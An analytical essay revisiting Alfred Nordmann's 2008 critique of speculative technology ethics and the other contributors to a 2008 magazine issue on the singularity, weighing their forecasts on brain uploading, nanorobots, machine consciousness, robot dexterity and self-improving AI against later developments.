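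These concerns were sensible, but the examples do not show that one debate displaced the other. That would be true only if the people writing about mind-reading would otherwise have written about deep-brain stimulation. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, cites a study in which enhancement had the largest growth in publications of any subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine. This growth does not show that enhancement replaced work on other subjects. Rueda adds that many of the same ethicists also work on topics like vaccine distribution, and that the profession is growing.

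Later research has weakened the privacy example. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford found that speech implants could pick up some words that people only imagined saying. They tested a mental password that keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of it. The implants are still far from reading thoughts in general, but the researchers building them already took privacy seriously enough to design a safeguard.

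### The case for looking ahead

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to *If and Then* in the journal *NanoEthics* in 2008. She called speculation a red herring and argued for concentrating on whatever is most valuable, now or in the future. In her view, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can favour preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough, and refusing to discuss speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without moral guidance. Rueda reports that Roache also said a pressing current issue may distract from a more important future one. Rueda adds that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

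There is also a practical reason to start early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time they are clear. Nordmann's preference for discussing developments already under way avoids bad forecasts, but it sometimes means the discussion starts late.

Neither side writes the disagreement out as a formula, but one helps. Early work on a possible technology is worth doing when

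p × r × L > B

where p is the probability that the technology arrives, L is the harm it would then do, r is the share of that harm which early work would prevent, and B is the good the same effort would do elsewhere. Roache's argument relies on L being large. Nordmann's relies on p being tiny or unknowable. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) sharpens his side of it by noting that "risk" usually means probability multiplied by impact, so the word promises too much when the probability is a sheer unknown.

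If the forecast proves right, the complaint that ethicists squandered their attention on an incredible future fails, though they may still have made a poor bet on the evidence they had. The opportunity-cost argument then survives only if r was small, because the early debate got the details wrong, could have waited, or had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Gene editing is an example of the last case. Philosophers argued about designer babies for decades before researchers could make one. The medical ethicist Robert Ranisch recounts that experiments on embryos had shown by 2015 that it was possible in principle, and that the birth of two girls with edited genomes came to light at a summit in Hong Kong in 2018. The scientist responsible, He Jiankui, had ignored a broad agreement that it was too early to try. The philosophers had speculated about something real, but another paper on whether parents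 may choose their children's traits would not have stopped him, though better enforcement might have.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, proposed a compromise. He argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it can never count as applied ethics. He would call it explorative philosophy. This concedes much to Nordmann, because explorative philosophy gives no guidance on what to do now. Nordmann did not object to imagining enhanced people to learn what we value, much as Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him. He wrote that philosophers take such scenarios seriously enough to learn from them without believing them.

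Nordmann and Rueda are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest, and Nordmann and his critics now disagree mostly about how to recognise a future worth preparing for. Rueda recommends "anticipatory" ethics, in which ethicists work with scientists and use foresight methods to compare several possible futures, keeping pure speculation for theoretical questions. He accepts that enhancement probably deserves less attention than more urgent problems, but thinks it still deserves some. Nordmann proposes a simpler test in *If and Then*, where he says a reasonable extrapolation can be recognised by its role in justifying research that somebody is currently funding. The test is useful but more permissive than he seems to have noticed, because a wildly speculative vision would pass if a wealthy believer funded research on it.

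Some writers have carried the dispute over to AI. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* discusses Nordmann's critique and uses AI to illustrate what a less speculative approach would study, namely design choices, potential uses and the direct effects of those uses. Seth Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, considers the related objections that looking ahead feeds hype, distracts from present harms and relies on technological determinism. He defends looking ahead within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. He then asks whether radically transformative AI lies inside that horizon, and someone persuaded by Nordmann would renew the dispute over that question. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing, makes a case for speculation that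 does not depend on the forecast, because speculation can bring out values and questions that nobody would otherwise have raised.

### A drop of blood

Nordmann accepted that a lab on a chip could take many more measurements from a single drop of blood, but he doubted that this would soon lead doctors to routinely tell patients about incurable diseases they would develop later. Predicting someone's future health with near certainty would take great advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology as well as quicker analysis, and doctors already had more data than they could use.

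The dilemma already existed in 2008. People at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, had been able to take a direct genetic test since 1993. International guidelines on counselling them existed by 1990, so thinking ahead had been useful. Predictions of demand, however, were too high. In surveys before testing began, most people at risk said they would want to know, but in most countries fewer than a fifth have taken the test.

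Theranos, a Californian company, seemed for a while to prove Nordmann wrong. It said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos used its own device for only a small fraction of its tests and conventional machines for the rest. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

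Theranos's failure does not support Nordmann's argument, because the company failed at the step he had granted. It could not get reliable measurements from a drop of blood, so it never reached the harder problem of what they meant for a patient's future. The case does not fit his account of trust very well either. The board was full of former statesmen and generals who could not judge the technology, while the medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in February 2015, months before the exposé, that the company had published almost nothing for other scientists to check.

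Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease are a better comparison. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first such test, made by Fujirebio, which measures the ratio of two proteins, p-tau217 and beta-amyloid 1-42. The agency relied on 499 samples from people with cognitive impairment. Brain scans or spinal-fluid tests found amyloid plaques, a hallmark of the disease, in 91.7 percent of those with a positive blood test, and found none in 97.3 percent of those with a negative one. Just under a fifth of the blood test results were indeterminate. In October 2025 the agency cleared a Roche test that helps family doctors rule the disease out.

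Both tests are for people aged 55 or over who already have symptoms or complaints of cognitive decline, and doctors have to interpret the results alongside other evidence. The tests use blood from a vein and large laboratory analysers, not a lab on a chip, and they depend on decades of research into which proteins accompany the disease. Nordmann had described this long path, and seventeen years after his essay it had led to better diagnosis of people who were already ill.

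Predicting dementia in healthy people is harder, partly because fewer of them have plaques. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90 percent of people with plaques and 90 percent of people without them. In a clinic where half the patients have plaques, 90 percent of positive results are right. Among healthy people of whom a fifth have plaques, the figure drops to 69 percent, and some of those people will die of something else before they develop dementia.

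Still, people outside the clinic have begun to face the question Nordmann set aside. Two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slow decline in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease but do not cure it. To recruit people without symptoms for a trial of donanemab, its maker, Eli Lilly, tested their blood for p-tau217, a marker of the disease. Those who joined learned that they had signs of Alzheimer's.

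## The issue's other sceptics and the case for self-improving machines

Most of the other sceptics in the June 2008 issue expected intelligent machines eventually, and some expected conscious ones. They disputed the date or doubted that people would soon move their minds into computers, and they argued from research on brains, molecules and robots. Nordmann objected instead to arguing by extrapolating a trend.

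### The brain's code

John Horgan's lead article, *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), disputes how singularitarians estimate the brain's computing power. They count the electrical pulses between nerve cells, treat each as one operation, and conclude that computers will soon match the brain. Horgan replies that nobody knows what the pulses mean. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman said that a brain given exactly the same input twice never produces the same set of signals. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory, said "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a mind. The information might lie in how often a cell fires, in the exact timing of its pulses, or in many cells firing together. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his later version for Scientific American, Horgan argues that uploading will be impossible until someone deciphers this code.

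The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the same issue, thought that someone who knew how each part of each nerve cell turns inputs into outputs could upload a brain by simulating all the parts together. The copy should behave like the original even if nobody understood why. The roundworm is an awkward case for this plan. Koch and Tononi (2008) note in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* that scientists had mapped its 302 nerve cells and their connections by 1986, but that more than two decades later nobody had a working model of how they function.

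Research on fruit flies has since given Hanson some support. In 2024 researchers published a map of the nearly 140,000 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring to build a simple simulation that predicted which cells make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But Horgan's doubts about uploading still look sound, because a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and a lifetime of memories is much harder to recover than a feeding reflex.

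They matter much less for artificial intelligence. Horgan reports that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky admitted that the most powerful computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. This was already becoming outdated. Microsoft had built a security check for websites on the assumption that only people could sort such photographs, but in 2008 a program that Philippe Golle had trained on labelled examples sorted 83 percent of them correctly. By 2014 the winner of a public contest had reached 99 percent with an artificial neural network, which its makers could build without knowing the brain's code.

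### Warm, wet bodies

Many singularitarians expected tiny robots to do the uploading, and to repair the body in the meantime. The physicist Richard Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, traces these robots to Eric Drexler's designs for rigid cogs and gears a few atoms across. Jones accepts that complicated machinery can work on this scale, because living cells are full of it. The ribosome, for instance, reads a strand of genetic instructions and builds a protein to match. But he objects to Drexler's rigid designs because, inside a body, heat makes small parts shake and water molecules batter them from every side. Proteins are soft and work by changing shape amid this motion, while a gear works only if its teeth stay in place.

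Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied in the comments on Jones's blog post *Coming soon (or not)*. He said nobody proposed to put the atom-by-atom factories inside people. They would operate elsewhere, in a vacuum and very cold if necessary, and make heat-tolerant robots about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Jones answered that he knew this, and that the finished robots would still depend on mechanical parts for power, sensing and computing. He also doubted that cooling would help much, since liquid nitrogen only halves the size of the vibrations. His figure is right because the vibrations grow with the square root of absolute temperature, and body temperature (310 kelvin) is about four times the temperature of liquid nitrogen (77 kelvin).

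Another commenter, in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, thought the two sides were closer than they looked, because Drexler's first paper had proposed starting with engineered proteins. If so, Jones has still been closer to right about what would work first. The most widely used medical nanotechnology so far is probably the mRNA vaccine against Covid-19. It is a fatty particle with no gears, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, that carries instructions into a cell, where the cell's own ribosomes do the manufacturing.

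In the exchange on Jones's blog, a commenter called Steven also made a complaint that applies to Nordmann. He wrote that many of the issue's articles would improve if they replaced "the singularity" with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas". Jones replied that critics can only address a movement's most prominent spokesman. That is reasonable for a magazine article, but refuting Kurzweil does not refute people who, like Anissimov, use "the singularity" to mean only that someone will build a mind cleverer than a human one.

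### A test for conscious machines

Koch and Tononi, both neuroscientists, thought someone would eventually build a conscious machine, though not in the next few decades by simulating a brain. They argued that consciousness does not require language, memory, emotion or contact with the world, since patients who lack one or another of these are still conscious. In their theory, it requires integrated information. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera can be in 2^1,000,000 states, but its million light detectors work independently, so the camera is not conscious. A brain also has an enormous number of possible states, but its parts affect each other so much that nobody can divide the experience into pieces.

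They proposed a test in which a machine is shown a picture, such as a film still of a man pointing a gun at another man among shelves of bottles, and asked what is going on. It should answer that this is a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and explain why the second man has his hands up. To count as being as conscious as a person, it would have to do this for any scene, so well that a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's. In 2008 no program came close. They expected software that could label thousands of objects "very soon", but thought it would still raise a false alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol.

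Since about 2023, AI models have described pictures like this, including the toy pistols. It is less clear whether any model passes the strict version. An Vo and colleagues showed in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) that leading models often counted four legs on an animal with a fifth leg added, because they relied on what such animals usually look like. Few people would make that mistake if asked to count.

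Koch and Tononi's test turned out to be a good forecast of what would be hard for AI, but it is a poor test of consciousness. Even for them, a perfect score would not settle whether a machine is conscious, because their theory says that consciousness depends on how a system's parts are connected, and the test examines only what the system says. In 2008 they assumed that the two would go together, but Koch no longer does. In *Proust among the Machines* (2019), he expects algorithms to keep improving, perhaps until one can write a great novel, but he argues that experience does not come from computation and that an ordinary digital computer has almost none, however clever its program.

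### Four childlike abilities

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), agreed that people are machines and that engineers could in principle build others as intelligent. He expected this to happen gradually, not in a sudden "big bang", while people also added machinery to themselves. He strongly suspected that human-level machines would not arrive before 2030. They would need four abilities that children have, and he thought developing these might take ten years or a hundred. He elaborated in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* (2018).

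| Ability | Brooks's examples | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Recognising an oddly shaped chair; learning what a giraffe is from one drawing | Largely achieved for pictures |
| Language of a four-year-old | Following a long conversation, hypotheticals and nonsense; knowing whose turn it is to speak | Achieved in writing; weaker among several speakers |
| Dexterity of a six-year-old | Tying shoelaces, using chopsticks and folding clothes in an unfamiliar place | Not achieved |
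| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Knowing that someone else holds a false belief | Passes many written tests; competence disputed |

The last row shows how hard these milestones are to judge. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that the model GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief problems, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had found that an earlier model failed when he made small changes to such problems, such as putting the hidden object in a transparent container. Brooks asks for competence as judged by informed people with long experience of the system, so he would not accept a test score. His standard guards against machines trained to pass the test, but it also lets a determined sceptic deny indefinitely that a milestone has been reached.

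Brooks (2019) makes firmer claims in a list of dated predictions. He expected a program that could hold a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns to be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and to appear in products in 2025. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so he was about right. He expected dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040 and, after 2049, a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

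Brooks has become more insistent about hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while companies train their robots largely on videos of people at work, which contain no record of touch. He expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will not look much like people. In February 2026, he called the all-purpose humanoid assistant "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

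Brooks was right that progress would be gradual and dexterity difficult. But the kind of machine that matters most to the singularity argument does not need all four of his abilities, because a program can do AI research without being able to tie a shoelace.

### The technologists

The magazine also asked well-known technologists for short opinions. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how minds make analogies, thought machines would become conscious and might one day replace humanity, but doubted that a singularity would happen in "the next couple of centuries". Gordon Moore, in "Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity", did not expect a singularity for a long time. He admitted that he did not know why he felt that way, though he mentioned the human hand, much as Brooks would.

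Hofstadter has since changed his mind. In June 2022 he published silly questions that he and a colleague had asked the language model GPT-3, along with its confident answers. One question was when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time. A year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that his beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. Asked what he meant by "soon", he said that part of him thought five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. His change of mind shows how little evidence supported the earlier estimate of two centuries, though it does not show that the new estimate is right.

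The psychologist Steven Pinker's view was closest to Nordmann's. He saw no reason at all to expect a singularity, and said that being able to picture a future does not make it likely, citing the domed cities and jet-pack commuting he had heard about as a child. He also said that raw processing power does not solve every problem. Because Pinker was criticizing the reasoning behind the singularity, changing its predicted date would not answer his objections.

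Unlike Nordmann, Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, argued directly against runaway self-improvement. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, possibly quite soon. But he thought that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time, and that exponential growth eventually runs out of matter and energy. The training argument is weaker, since a machine's owner can train it once and copy the result. He was right that resources limit growth, but that limit could be far above human intelligence.

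### The argument Nordmann left out

Nordmann never argues against self-improving machines, as a reader called Babua pointed out within days of publication. Babua asked whether the computing power available at a physical limit to Moore's Law might be more than enough for a self-improving intelligence.

I. J. Good's argument is the most serious objection to the essay. It reasons from a cause, machines that can design better machines, so the criticism that it only extrapolates from past trends does not apply to it. Slow progress in the past does not refute it either, because past research depended on human researchers, whose numbers could not grow very quickly.

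The model of knowledge growth described earlier can be extended to show what the argument needs. Add the amount of research effort R, so that

X′ = gR^λX^φ

where λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same equipment. With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, percentage growth slows down, as Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest it would. Now suppose that AI does the research and that effort grows in proportion to X. Then R^λX^φ becomes X^(λ+φ), and what matters is whether λ + φ is greater than 1. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, the sum is 1.25 and growth explodes, until something outside the model stops it. If λ is only 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and percentage growth still slows down eventually. Ideas can therefore be getting harder to find and an intelligence explosion still be possible. The likeliest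 obstacle is that experiments need chips and electricity, which more AI researchers do not automatically provide.

Clear evidence that AI was speeding up research would not prove that an explosion had begun. An explosion requires each speed-up to cause another, and progress that runs steadily at twice its old rate is still ordinary exponential growth. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than before, but this could be due to more spending as well as to AI doing research, so it does not show whether an explosion has begun.

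Nordmann could have replied that in 2008 nobody had a self-improving machine or knew how to build one, so the argument turned a possibility into an expectation. That would have been a fair criticism of anyone who used Moore's Law to date the singularity, but it would not have justified the essay's subtitle, which calls the story of the singularity "wrong".

### Hanson's economics

In a 2 June 2008 comment on the online essay, Hanson granted that Nordmann had reasonably questioned whether progress had accelerated and whether Moore's Law would last or apply elsewhere. But he said his own reasons for expecting a singularity were "not based on these claims". He gave those reasons in his article *Economics Of The Singularity*, which also says that data on world output offer little support for a recent acceleration.

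One of Hanson's reasons is historical. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. Each change took less time than a single doubling had taken before it. Hanson writes that another jump of the same size would leave the world economy doubling every week to every month, but his own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

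This extrapolates from only two jumps, though he suggests two earlier ones, in the growth of brains and of the universe, which he calls very speculative. He admits that "we would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but thinks it foolish to ignore them. His dates for the next jump are as unstable as Nordmann would predict. Counting how many times the economy doubled in each era makes it look overdue, while a comparison with the growth of brains puts it around 2075. Ten years earlier, in a paper summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he had taken historical trends to suggest faster growth in about 150 years.

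His other reason is much better, because it explains how a jump could happen. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything. Even radical nanotechnology, by comparison, would mostly cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the US economy. A textbook formula, which Hanson does not use, makes the point. Let output be

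Y = K^(1/3)L^(2/3)

where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. If factories can make the workers too, doubling both doubles output, and the extra output can pay for the next doubling. Hanson adds that the price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and that computers would improve faster still when more people used and studied them.

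Hanson's argument does not require a machine cleverer than a person, and he thought an intelligence explosion unlikely any time soon. His argument and Good's are therefore separate reasons to expect a singularity, and Nordmann answers neither. Hanson's mechanism uses one trend, the falling price of computing, but that trend mainly affects how fast growth would be. Even if the price stopped falling, growth would rise if machines cost less than people and took less time to make than a worker takes to grow up.

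The weak point in Hanson's argument is his assumption about which jobs machines will take. He pictures human tasks as land and machine tasks as a rising sea. If much of the land is a flat plateau, a small rise floods nearly all of it at once. He expected a plateau because he thought the first human-level machines would be copies of human brains, with the same strengths and weaknesses as people. The AI that companies built has very uneven abilities. It writes software well but cannot reliably clear a table, so machines are taking over tasks in stages, and the tasks that still need people limit how fast the rest of the economy can grow. The world economy grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the mid-2020s, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double. Hanson said that if the next transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, annual output will be doubling every year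 within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, but no such departure has appeared yet.

### Who answered whom

Hanson read the whole issue and was disappointed. He complained on his blog that the editors had printed a bolder opening than he had sent them. His last draft said that a great economic discontinuity "may" come, but the printed version said he expected one. He was more saddened that the contributors hardly engaged with each other, writing that "only Vinge directly responds to others". Vinge replied to Nordmann, discussed Hanson's image of the rising sea, and conceded to Brooks that the singularity might not happen if thinking is not computation at all. Hanson offered to debate the others but feared they would think him too low in status to bother with. He tried to engage Nordmann in a comment under his essay, but Nordmann did not reply there.
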